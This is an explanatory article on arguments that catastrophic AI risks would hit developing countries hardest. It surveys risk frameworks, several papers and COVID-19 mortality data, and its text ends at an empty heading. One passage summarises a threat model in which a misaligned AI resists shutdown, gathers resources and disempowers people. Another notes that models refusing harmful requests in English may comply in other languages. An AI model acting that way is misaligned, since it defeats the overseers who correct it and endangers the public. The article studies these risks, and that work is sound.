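# Arguments that catastrophic AI risks would fall hardest on developing countries

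## What does it mean to say AI catastrophes would hit poorer countries hardest?

Some researchers, diplomats and heads of government argue that an AI catastrophe would do most harm in developing countries. The World Bank classes these countries as low- or middle-income, and diplomats often prefer to call much the same group the "Global South". People who make this argument have in mind engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, mass job losses and the concentration of power in a few hands. They conclude that developing countries should care about the safety of the most advanced AI systems, even though almost none of these countries build such systems.

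The claim sounds simple. But "hardest" can mean several things, and a country can come first on one measure and last on another.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic harm

"Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines it by capability rather than by a fixed threshold for model size or computing power. The report also includes agents, which are software built on top of models that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Only a few economies can build the most advanced chips, data centres and models, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). For people in nearly every developing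 country, frontier AI is therefore something they import or something that somebody abroad might use against them.

There is no agreed size at which harm becomes catastrophic. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) compares existing thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and New York's at 100 people or $1 billion. Ireri and colleagues propose a threshold of grave injury or death for thousands of people, or a loss equal to 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). The harm must also come suddenly and be something that would not have happened without frontier AI.

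Replacing a dollar threshold with a share of GDP makes the threshold much lower for small economies. São Tomé and Príncipe has a GDP of about $822 million, so the 5% threshold is roughly $40 million. A loss of $1 billion, the threshold in the two American states, would be more than the country produces in a year.

A harm must also be sudden to count as a catastrophe in this argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control (AI systems acting against human intentions while people cannot reliably stop them) and effects on the labour market. An outbreak or an attack on a payment system can do its damage in weeks. Job losses that build up over twenty years would be too gradual to count, however large they grew, and would be better described as a social problem. The World Internet Conference uses a narrower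 category of catastrophic risk, centred on loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. People who make the argument about developing countries generally use the term more broadly, to mean a chance of sudden harm on a very large scale from any cause.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers break risk into three parts. The *hazard* is the harmful event itself. *Exposure* is the people, assets or activities that the hazard can reach. *Vulnerability* is how much harm a given hazard does to whatever it reaches. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, describes risk as the result of these three interacting, and a common shorthand multiplies them:

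Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Multiplying the three terms gives an expected yearly loss if hazard is a yearly probability, exposure is the value within reach and vulnerability is the fraction lost. For example, if there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that reaches $10 billion of assets and destroys a fifth of them, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If any term is zero, the loss is zero, so a village that uses only cash loses nothing directly when a mobile payment network goes down. A fourth term, *resilience*, is the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Low resilience makes a society more vulnerable and prolongs its losses.

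Two earthquakes in 2010 illustrate the model. Both had a magnitude of 7.0 and struck near a large city. In Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti, about a quarter of a million people died. In Christchurch, New Zealand, nobody could definitively link any death to the quake. Haigh and Amaratunga (2011), in *The contrasting fortunes of Christchurch and Port-au-Prince*, attribute much of the difference to building codes, which New Zealand enforced and Haiti lacked. They also admit that luck played a part. The epicentre was 16 miles from the centre of Port-au-Prince and more than 30 from Christchurch, so the shaking in the two cities differed somewhat. The New Zealand quake also came at 4:35 in the morning, when most people were at home in timber-framed houses that could flex. Vulnerability therefore explains a large part of the gap in deaths, but not all of it.

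### Three meanings of "hardest"

News reports tend to rank disasters by dollars, which makes rich countries look like the main victims because they have more to lose. In 2010, Chile had a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, much stronger than Haiti's that year. According to Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath*, the damage was $32.7 billion in Chile and $8.7 billion in Haiti. Chile's losses equaled roughly a fifth of its annual GDP, while Haiti's were more than its entire annual GDP.

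If we set aside losses in dollars, "hardest" could mean the most deaths in total, the most deaths per capita, or the largest share of national income lost. The following example uses an invented outbreak that reaches four invented countries.

| Country | People | Income per person | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people | Income lost | Share of national income lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, lower-middle-income | 1 billion | $3,000 | **500,000** | 50 | $60 billion | 2% |
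| Small, low-income | 20 million | $1,000 | 40,000 | **200** | $1 billion | 5% |
| Tourist island, upper-middle-income | 1 million | $10,000 | 300 | 30 | $1.5 billion | **15%** |
| Rich | 50 million | $50,000 | 20,000 | 40 | $75 billion | 3% |

Each of the three developing countries is hit hardest on one measure. The island has the fewest deaths on either measure of deaths but by far the worst economic loss, because visitors stop coming. The rich country loses a larger share of its income than the large lower-middle-income country, even though its people are far richer.

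Total deaths are the weakest of the three measures for this argument. Most people live in low- and middle-income countries, so most deaths in any worldwide disaster would probably occur there even if everyone faced the same risk. That would matter morally, but it would not show that people in those countries were more vulnerable.

Deaths per head are more informative, particularly when calculated only among people the hazard reached. *Economic Losses, Poverty and Disasters 1998-2017*, a report by the UN's disaster risk office (UNISDR) and a Belgian research centre, gives the death rate from natural disasters since 2000 among people living in the affected areas as 130 per million in low-income countries and 18 per million in high-income ones. Limiting the comparison to affected areas removes most of the effect of exposure, so the sevenfold gap is decent evidence that poverty makes disasters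 deadlier.

Losses as a share of income show a less clear pattern. In the same data, only Puerto Rico is among both the ten places with the largest dollar losses and the ten with the largest losses relative to GDP. Haiti ranks first for relative losses, but Puerto Rico ranks second, so high-income places can suffer heavy relative losses too. Size matters as well as poverty, because one storm can cover the whole of a small economy. *GAR 2025* (2025), from UNDRR, the new name for UNISDR, puts disaster losses in Micronesia at 46.1% of GDP in 2023, compared with 0.03% in 2006. Poor countries also record their losses less often. UNISDR found loss figures for 53% of disasters in high-income countries and 13% in low-income ones, so the true gap may well be wider than the recorded one.

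These measures are easy to confuse when the subject is AI. Ireri and colleagues consider how a $200 billion catastrophe would affect Kenya and the United Kingdom. The loss would equal about 150% of Kenya's yearly output and 6% of Britain's. But this comparison assumes that both countries would lose the same amount. A cyberattack that cost Britain $200 billion would almost certainly cost Kenya far less, because Kenya has less for it to damage. The example is better evidence about each country's ability to recover. Kenya has around $10 billion in foreign reserves to draw on, while Britain has about $175 billion and can borrow the rest.

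### The vulnerability argument

With these terms in place, the argument comes down to six premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI could cause, or help people to cause, a catastrophe: the hazard is real.
2. The hazard crosses borders.
3. Poorer states are at least as exposed to it as richer ones.
4. Poorer states are less resilient.
5. Frontier safety would reduce the hazard. (Frontier safety means measures that developers and their regulators apply to advanced models, such as testing, safeguards, incident reporting and limits on pace.)
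6. Poorer states can influence frontier safety.

Therefore, poorer states should support frontier safety.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and if all four hold, poorer states have a great deal at stake. Premises 5 and 6 concern strategy, specifically whether the proposed remedy works and whether these governments can help bring it about. The six premises together do not quite establish the conclusion, which also requires that the benefits of supporting frontier safety outweigh the drawbacks, including whatever a country loses if AI progress slows down.

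The empirical premises are not equally secure. On the hazard, the United Nations (2026) reported in July that its scientific panel on AI had found that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The World Internet Conference is more cautious about the extreme cases. It counts criminal misuse and damage to critical systems among harms that have already happened, but says that the conditions that could set off a true catastrophe are still poorly understood. The premise that AI risks cross borders is less controversial. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, who said before a summit in Barbados in November that developers may build the models in a couple of places, but "the risk can travel anywhere".

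The argument looks weakest on exposure, at least for some harms. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, and 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. On those numbers, premise 3 is false for job losses. The conclusion could still hold, because risk is the product of exposure and other factors, but each lost job would have to do about three times as much damage in a poorer country just to make up the difference.

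The claim that poorer countries are less resilient is easier to defend. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Six teams leave most of the roughly two dozen low-income countries without one, though some gap in the totals is expected because there are so few of these countries.

The strategic premises can fail in less obvious ways. Testing might make a model safe in the places its testers had in mind but miss problems elsewhere. This is the main worry of Ireri and colleagues, who point out that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and that evaluators in California or London have little reason to simulate unreliable power. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes African governments and researchers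 as having had little influence so far on how the world defines AI safety.

### A bridge between two agendas

The vulnerability argument is meant to connect two political agendas that developed separately, AI safety and development. The safety agenda gained momentum at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the first government institutes for testing AI followed in places such as the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Many in the Global South associate this agenda with rich countries. The development agenda is about getting AI's benefits to people who lack them. The World Bank speaks of poorer countries achieving in a decade what might otherwise take a century, and the South Centre (2026), a policy organisation of developing countries, lists benefit-sharing among those countries' priorities. The two agendas can conflict. Segun and colleagues warn that a narrow focus on technical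 safety may draw attention away from the social and economic harms to which Africa is more vulnerable.

If the argument is right, even a government that cares only about development has a reason to care about safety, since one catastrophe could wipe out years of growth. In the terms of the risk model, frontier safety work addresses the hazard. Capacity-building helps a country get the skills, computing power, data and institutions it needs to use, test and govern AI. It mainly addresses vulnerability, though it may also increase exposure as the country comes to depend on AI for more of its services. The Barbados summit covered both. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries without their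 own.

### India and Niger are both "developing"

One answer is unlikely to fit every country under the label. The World Bank sorts economies by annual national income per person. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) puts the current upper limits at $1,175 for low-income, $4,635 for lower-middle-income and $14,375 for upper-middle-income economies. ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the list, shows Niger as low-income and India as lower-middle-income. China is upper-middle-income, so the definition includes one of the two countries that produce most frontier AI. It excludes Barbados, the summit's co-host, which is high-income.

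A country can also change income group without becoming any safer. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census lowered its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its calculated income per person, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026).

The vulnerability argument has a problem because its premises fit different countries. Niger has very little to fall back on after a shock, but no AI company is likely to delay a release because Niger objects. India is a huge market with a large software industry, and its government can expect the companies that build frontier models to listen to it. It also has far more money and expertise than Niger to cope if something goes wrong.

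## Who has made the argument, and how?

Five publications from 2023 to 2026 contain much of the written case that developing countries have a stake in frontier AI safety. The earliest is about the kind of influence India has and what a large developing country could do about dangerous AI. It barely discusses how such a country could be harmed. Later authors described the harm, proposed a way to test for it and added reasons of national self-interest.

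Cecil Abungu, who coordinates an African research group called the ILINA Program, co-wrote four of the five papers. Sumaya Nur Adan, a research affiliate at Oxford, co-wrote three, including the one Abungu did not. The papers' agreement is therefore better seen as one research community working out a position than as five teams reaching it independently.

### Dangerous AI could run through India

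Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, objected that most research on preventing an AI catastrophe concentrated on the United States, China and Europe, as if countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could play only a marginal part. They ask readers to accept without argument that AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe if they can outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power. They then describe four ways a developing country could affect whether anyone builds such a system.

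Computing power is the most straightforward source of influence, because training a leading model takes enormous amounts of it and the country that hosts the machines can set rules for their use. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers, one of which ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there within ten years. American companies had so far trained their best models close to home, as with GPT-4 in Iowa. Abungu and colleagues think some training could move to India, because it does not require quick exchanges with distant users. India could then demand reports of large training runs and order a pause if a model showed dangerous behaviour. They concede that American law would remain the main control on American companies. They also assumed that a data centre would need at least 10 megawatts to train the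 best models. Training now takes far more power than that, so fewer countries could host it.

Workers in developing countries also help train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. One of OpenAI's contractors reportedly paid data labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments raise minimum wages and taxes in this industry, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build. They accept that rich companies might simply pay the extra cost. The proposal looks like the weakest of their ideas, because developers use human feedback largely to make models safer and more honest. A tax on it might lead them to use less of it, or to have other AI systems give the feedback.

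Dangerous models could also be made from open ones. When a developer publishes a model, anyone with modest equipment can fine-tune it, or train it a little further for a new purpose. In 2023 a team fine-tuned an open model from Meta on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The result, Vicuna, reached 92% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge. Stricter tests suggested that models trained this way had picked up ChatGPT's style better than its abilities, though a model called Orca did better by learning from a larger model's explanations. Someone in India or Singapore could fine-tune a powerful open model into a dangerous one, so the paper recommends that governments there require risk assessments. The idea still holds up, because the best open models are now only some months behind the leading closed ones.

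Abungu and colleagues use precedents to support their case for diplomacy. India spoke for developing countries at the 2015 climate talks in Paris, and under the final agreement developed countries should take the lead in cutting emissions. In 2001 South Africa and its allies got the World Trade Organization to confirm that governments could license cheap copies of patented medicines. Poorer countries did help to change global rules in these cases, but both times they won more freedom for themselves, whereas supporting frontier safety would mean asking for tighter limits on a technology they want. Abungu and colleagues warn that governments may back weaker international rules and relax their own data and labour laws if they come to regard highly capable AI as crucial for development.

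A government cannot decide which side to take from influence alone. The authors leave for later research the question of why a country like India should be concerned.

### Six reasons for concern

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They define highly capable AI more loosely, as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected it within five to ten years. They leave China and Singapore out of the Global South, although Singapore had been a main example of influence a year earlier. Each of their reasons to care, except the last, pairs something AI might do with a weakness that many developing countries already have.

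The argument starts with the economy. Many developing countries have relied on cheap labour to attract foreign business and sell exports. If AI can do the office work that foreign companies send abroad, and robots can later do the factory work, those companies may bring both home. Most of the gains would go to the countries that build the AI.

Their second reason is war. Autonomous weapons spare the attacker's own soldiers, which makes starting a war politically easier, and they give small groups abilities that once required an army. AI might also help people design biological weapons. Africa, Asia and the Middle East have long had the most armed conflicts, so Abungu and colleagues expect the effects to be worst there. Some researchers object that poor armies and militias lack the knowledge and computing power for such systems. Abungu and colleagues reply that outsiders often supply weapons,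 and point to accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have armed factions in Sudan.

AI could also keep dictators in power. Software agents could watch dissidents and block their posts around the clock, and an AI system under its owner's control would be less likely than a soldier to refuse an order on grounds of conscience. The authors think many developing countries have little protection against this, because they have corrupt courts, underfunded civil society groups and recent histories of repression.

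Their evidence on manipulation is thinner. They cite surveys in which people in developing countries trusted AI more, and research that links less education to belief in scientific misinformation. But people can trust AI without being easy to fool. One of the surveys they cite covers just four developing countries, including China, which they exclude from the Global South.

The fifth reason is cultural. Developers train models largely on Western text and judgements, so heavy use of these models could push other cultures aside. The paper cites a study which found that OpenAI's models gave far more secular answers after training with human feedback. The paper questions whether fine-tuning on local data would undo this.

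The last risk is mass death. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an advanced system will pursue the goals people intend. A system with the wrong goals might resist being switched off, gather resources and eventually disempower or kill people, possibly everyone.

Human extinction is the most catastrophic item on the list, but also the one where poverty makes the least difference, because it would be as bad for rich countries as for poor ones. Abungu and colleagues argue that mass death in the Global South would be especially unjust because richer countries build the technology and get most of the benefit. This may be right, but it is a point about fairness and does not show that poorer countries are more vulnerable. The economic, political and cultural reasons do depend on poorer countries' weaknesses, but most of that damage would build up over years.

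The authors doubt that governments could protect their citizens through domestic rules alone. People can get around a national ban with a virtual private network, and the data centres may be abroad. As far as the authors knew in 2024, no regulator in the Global South had investigated a use of AI. They therefore want governments to act while others are still developing the technology. They recommend that governments appoint expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, address its risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. They also want researchers and civil society to add pressure. They say little about what would make the companies listen.

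### A test for severe risks

In their 2026 taxonomy, Ireri and colleagues ask which risks are severe enough that safety testers should look for them in Africa. A risk must cross a threshold of harm and pass two further tests, amplification and suddenness. Someone must also trace a believable pathway from the cause to the harm.

The authors set the economic threshold at 5% of GDP because a country could probably still recover from such a loss. To settle on thousands of deaths or grave injuries as the human threshold, they looked at recent massacres and political crises in Africa:

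- Attacks in Axum, Ethiopia, killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours in 2020.
- The crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 people over five months.
- Burundi's political crisis of 2015 killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year.

They concluded that speed matters as well as scale, so thousands of casualties over months would qualify, as would hundreds within weeks. On deaths alone, Axum and Côte d'Ivoire meet this threshold and Burundi does not. The definition they finally recommend omits hundreds within weeks, so it is unclear whether Axum qualifies. The threshold also treats small countries inconsistently. It scales economic damage to GDP but not deaths to population, so an island state with a few hundred thousand people would have to suffer as many casualties as Nigeria to qualify.

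Amplification means that the harm crosses the threshold only because of frontier AI. The test comes from law, where courts often ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" somebody's action. The harm can come from an existing danger that AI magnifies, as well as from one that AI creates.

Sudden harm happens too fast for a society to cope in its ordinary ways. It can unfold over several months, and the authors draw no exact line between sudden and gradual harm.

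A pathway combines a hazard, a vulnerability and exposure, much as in disaster research. The paper's example is malaria. From 1955 the World Health Organization led a campaign to eradicate the disease, with little adaptation to local conditions. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The hazard was the same everywhere, but African health systems were weaker and the disease was widespread. By analogy, a safeguard that works for an AI model in California may not be enough in Kinshasa.

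Most of the six reasons from 2024 fail these tests. Economic decline, entrenched dictatorship and the loss of a culture would usually be too slow. Manipulation would count only if it set off something sudden. War and loss of control remain, but Ireri and colleagues found nothing distinctively African about how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals. Developers everywhere use the same training methods and similar model designs. Unfamiliar languages and conditions in Africa might expose a hidden fault, and weak health systems might make the results worse, but the fault could appear anywhere. Violent conflict is therefore the clearest example of a catastrophic risk to which African countries are especially vulnerable.

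### Incitement to mass violence, step by step

The authors do not apply the whole framework to any AI risk, but their discussion of conflict and poor internet access provides most of what is needed to do so. For example, the framework could be applied to an AI risk in a hypothetical country with a disputed election and a history of ethnic killing.

1. Testers start from a known harm, such as the deaths in Côte d'Ivoire.
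2. The hazard is an armed faction that uses a frontier model to write huge numbers of messages, each designed to exploit a local grievance.
3. The country is vulnerable because few people can check the claims and the security forces have taken sides.
4. Most people are offline, but they are still exposed, because the messages reach them by radio, text message and word of mouth.
5. Three thousand people die within three months, which crosses the threshold.
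6. Scattered clashes turn into massacres within a few weeks, so the harm is sudden.
7. Testers then ask whether the death toll would have crossed the threshold without AI.

The last step is the hardest and depends on judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. A crisis can kill thousands without frontier AI, as Côte d'Ivoire's did. If ordinary propaganda alone would have led to 600 deaths in the imagined country, then AI made the difference and the risk counts as severe. If it would have led to 2,500, the risk does not count as severe, even though AI added 500 deaths.

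Ireri and colleagues suggest several ways to make that judgement less arbitrary. Researchers can study past cases in which technology spread inflammatory material faster than institutions could respond. They can also have AI specialists estimate what models will be able to do and African conflict analysts estimate what would follow. For conflict zones, Ireri and colleagues recommend combining several methods so that the analysis covers local grievances, foreign support for armed groups and public trust in the security forces.

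If the risk still looks severe, evaluators can test whether a model will write incitement that fits local ethnic or political divisions. They would need to test in the languages people there use, because a model that refuses in English may comply in another. Testing the largest open models requires hardware that the paper estimates would cost between $40,000 and $300,000 or more, even second-hand.

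Because the framework examines how AI could magnify harms that have already happened, it cannot identify a completely new kind of catastrophe, as its authors acknowledge. Its practical advice is more specific than that of the earlier papers. It recommends that AI developers measure economic harm relative to the size of a country's economy and test their models under conditions typical of the Global South. It also recommends that African governments require safety testing in their AI laws and strategies.

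### Safety as national self-interest

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) wrote *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* for ministers who want AI in schools and hospitals quickly and may see these arguments as a reason for delay. The article was published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and "Global Majority" means much the same countries as "Global South". They state in one sentence that AI risks will probably fall disproportionately on states with fewer resources to absorb shocks. Most of the article is about what a country gains from safety.

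They argue that accidents and attacks are expensive and could reverse progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets for poverty, health and other matters that UN members adopted in 2015. Safety work prevents some of these losses, and it makes people more willing to use AI and investors more willing to fund it. Countries that help write international rules can also protect their own interests.

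The article draws on two earlier technologies. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on a nuclear power plant at Bataan that never operated, which the article offers as an example of the cost of ignoring local risks. M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, spread widely partly because people trusted its security. Both examples are reasonable, but they concern the safety of something a country installs or runs itself. A government could accept the whole argument, spend money on protecting its hospitals and payment systems, and still have no view on how OpenAI or DeepSeek should test a new model. The article also uses "AI safety" to cover bias and job disruption, so much of what it recommends has little to do with catastrophe.

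Their estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021 cannot be right. It would make the whole continent's GDP about $41 billion, but Ireri and colleagues put Kenya's alone at roughly $130 billion. If the dollar amount is correct, the share of GDP must be far below 10%. Costa Rica's national emergency after a ransomware attack in 2022 is a more reliable example of the damage such attacks can do.

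Segun and 24 colleagues also appeal to national interest, but they put more weight on sovereignty and human rights. They worry that African countries will come to depend on American and Chinese companies for AI models and the data centres that run them. Their broad list of harms includes police use of facial recognition in Uganda, doctored audio in Kenya's 2022 election, the loss of call-centre jobs, and electronic waste in Ghana. Few of these would come near the threshold in the 2026 taxonomy. They cite the 2024 paper by Abungu and colleagues for the claim that AI risks may be more severe in Africa because of existing vulnerabilities, and provide no separate evidence for it.

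The Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, looked for any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. It found some in 11 of the 41 African countries it covered (26.8%). Kenya was the only one with all three kinds of activity the survey looked for: government frameworks, government actions and work by outside groups. Researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, so the count omits later steps such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework.

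Segun and colleagues propose a five-point plan:

- base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most at risk;
- set up an African AI Safety Institute;
- teach the public about AI and its risks;
- build early warning systems for fake content and manipulation, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
- hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The institute comes closest to frontier safety, since part of its job would be to test the most advanced models. Testing them would require computing power, and Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

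### Vulnerability, leverage or national benefit?

| Publication | Year | Main basis of the argument | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abungu and colleagues | 2023 | Leverage | Facts about data centres, labour and skills, plus diplomatic precedents |
| Abungu and colleagues | 2024 | Vulnerability | Plausible cases, supported by data on conflict, trust and education |
| Segun and colleagues | 2025 | Vulnerability, sovereignty and rights | Reported incidents and a count of safety activity |
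| Wiaterek and colleagues | 2025 | National benefit | Two historical examples and estimates of cybercrime losses |
| Ireri and colleagues | 2026 | Vulnerability | A threshold and tests for judging cases |

The arguments from leverage and vulnerability are hard to combine because they fit different countries. The 2023 argument from leverage works best for India and for Singapore, which the World Bank classes as high-income. The arguments from vulnerability work best for countries with weak institutions and small economies, which have few data centres to regulate and little weight in trade talks. The argument from national benefit applies to nearly every country, but it mainly supports safety work at home.

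The measurements in these publications mostly describe existing conditions, such as how many conflicts a region has or how many governments have acted on AI safety. They do not show how much harm AI would add.

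## Would an AI-enabled pandemic do most harm in poorer countries?

Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with the help of AI, so the best evidence about who would suffer comes from COVID-19, and it only partly supports the argument that poorer countries are more vulnerable. An infected person of a given age was about twice as likely to die in a developing country as in a rich one. But COVID-19 mostly killed old people, who make up a much smaller share of the population in poorer countries. The poorest countries seem to have lost a smaller share of their people than rich countries did, though a different disease could easily reverse that.

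### Why AI may make engineered outbreaks more likely

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats. NTI's *Risky Business*, a briefing on the Global South, describes two ways AI could increase the biological danger. It could make biological weapons easier to develop, so that more people could make them, and it could help someone design an agent more harmful than existing ones.

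The leading American developers take the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic seriously enough to test for it. Ireri and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all include biological threats among the severe risks in their safety policies, and that Britain's AI Security Institute studies them too. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that biological weapons were one way poorly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. He asked for international agreements banning the use of AI to develop such weapons.

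None of this shows how likely an attack is. Testing for a risk shows only that a company considers it possible. There is much better data on who dies once a new disease is spreading.

### Who died of COVID-19

Official counts of COVID-19 deaths are unreliable because many countries tested few people and registered few deaths. Epidemiologists prefer to estimate *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. This includes people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. The World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported.

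An earlier WHO estimate covered only 2020 and 2021. PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas, breaks it down by income group in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. The two sets of figures give rather different impressions.

| Income group | Share of excess deaths, 2020–2021 (earlier estimate) | Share of excess deaths, 2020–2023 (2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 24% |
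| Upper-middle | 28% | 35% |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 37% |
| Low | 4% | 4% |

Some of the change comes from the longer period and better methods, and some from reclassification. WHO's new figures use the World Bank's 2026 classification, and by then Russia had moved up to the high-income group. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts Russia's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 1.07 million, or about 7% of the world total. Russia's move alone could therefore account for most of the rise in the high-income share.

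On the newer figures, low-income countries had fewer deaths per head than the world average, and high-income countries had more. Low-income countries have about 8% of the world's people and had 4% of the deaths, while high-income countries have roughly a sixth of the people and had almost a quarter of the deaths. Middle-income countries had nearly three quarters of the deaths, which is about their share of the world's people.

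WHO also estimates what each income group's death rate would have been if all the groups had the same mix of old and young people. This age adjustment substantially lowers the rates for high- and upper-middle-income countries and raises those for low- and lower-middle-income countries. The unadjusted rate is the better measure of how much harm a country suffered, while the adjusted rate is closer to a measure of its vulnerability.

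Many of the worst-hit places were neither rich nor very poor. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* found about 270 excess deaths per 100,000 people in central and eastern Europe and central Asia over 2020 and 2021, compared with 199 in Latin America and the Caribbean and 90 in the study's high-income group. Bulgaria had the highest rate of any country. In Peru, according to Msemburi and colleagues, deaths were 97% higher than expected. Much of eastern Europe has an old population and weaker health care than western Europe, which made COVID-19 especially deadly there. This doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Lesotho had the second-highest rate and its population is poor and young.

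One pooled analysis gives the vulnerability argument more support. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* combined 20 studies covering 79 countries and found 133 excess deaths per 100,000 people in lower-middle-income countries, 150 in upper-middle-income countries and 76 in high-income countries. However, the uncertainty range for lower-middle-income countries is 75 to 192, so their true rate could be about the same as in high-income countries. The estimate for Africa is so uncertain that there may have been no excess deaths there.

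### Twice as deadly at the same age

To compare how deadly COVID-19 was in different places, researchers need to know how many people caught it, including those who never took a test. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2022) used 62 studies from 25 developing countries that looked for antibodies in the blood of randomly chosen members of the public. All the samples were from before March 2021. The paper divided deaths by estimated infections to get the *infection fatality rate*, the share of infected people who die.

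At a given age, this rate was roughly double that in high-income countries. But the median for whole populations was about 0.5%, much the same as in high-income countries, because the younger population roughly offset poorer health care.

The surveys also found that old people in most of these places had caught the virus about as often as younger adults. In rich countries, old people had caught it much less often than younger adults. In terms of the risk model, old people in developing countries were more exposed and more vulnerable than those in rich countries.

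Levin and colleagues conclude that the burden of COVID-19 was "far higher" in developing countries. Since the overall fatality rates were about equal, this conclusion depends on a larger share of people there having caught the virus, which was true early in the pandemic. Surveys in rich countries in 2020 generally found antibodies in fewer than 10% of people, while many places in developing countries had much higher levels. Most people in rich countries did catch the virus eventually, but usually after being vaccinated.

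Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, also found that COVID-19 was deadlier at a given age in poorer countries, and they linked fatality rates to inequality as well. New York City's first wave was deadlier for people under 65 than the epidemics in most of the other places they compared, which included Mexico and Brazil. Owusu-Boaitey, Böttcher and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement between seroprevalence- and model-based estimates of COVID-19 burden*, reach the same conclusion about poorer countries. Three of them also worked on the 2022 paper, so their result is not a fully independent check.

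### When a younger population outweighs worse health care

A country can be more vulnerable to a disease at every age and still lose a smaller share of its people. In an invented example, country A is poor and 3% of its people are over 65, while country B is rich and 23% are. Everyone in both countries catches the same disease. In B it kills 5% of people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. In A both rates are double.

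Country A: (3% × 10%) + (97% × 0.2%) = 0.49% of the population

Country B: (23% × 5%) + (77% × 0.1%) = 1.23% of the population

B loses about two and a half times as large a share of its people as A does. For A to lose as many, its death rates would have to be about five times B's.

Now suppose the disease kills 1% of people at every age in B and 2% in A. Age structure no longer matters, and A loses twice as large a share of its population as B. A disease that mainly killed small children would be even worse for A, because A has more of them.

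The first case is fairly close to COVID-19. Before good data existed, *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities and health system* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) adjusted fatality rates from rich countries for the age, sex and existing illnesses of people elsewhere. It predicted that the virus would kill 0.11% of infected people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. The paper treated the African figure as a minimum because the calculation assumed rich-country medical care. Even doubled, the African figure would be only about a fifth of the figure for the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific.

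Other diseases have been much deadlier to the young than COVID-19. The 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults. Msemburi and colleagues cite an estimate that it killed about 1% of the world's population, which would be 75 million people today. In 2021, the worst year of COVID-19, excess deaths were 0.13% of the world's population. There is no particular reason to expect an engineered pathogen to kill as few young people as COVID-19 did, so the COVID-19 death toll could be a misleading guide to which countries would lose most.

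### How much of Africa's low toll is real?

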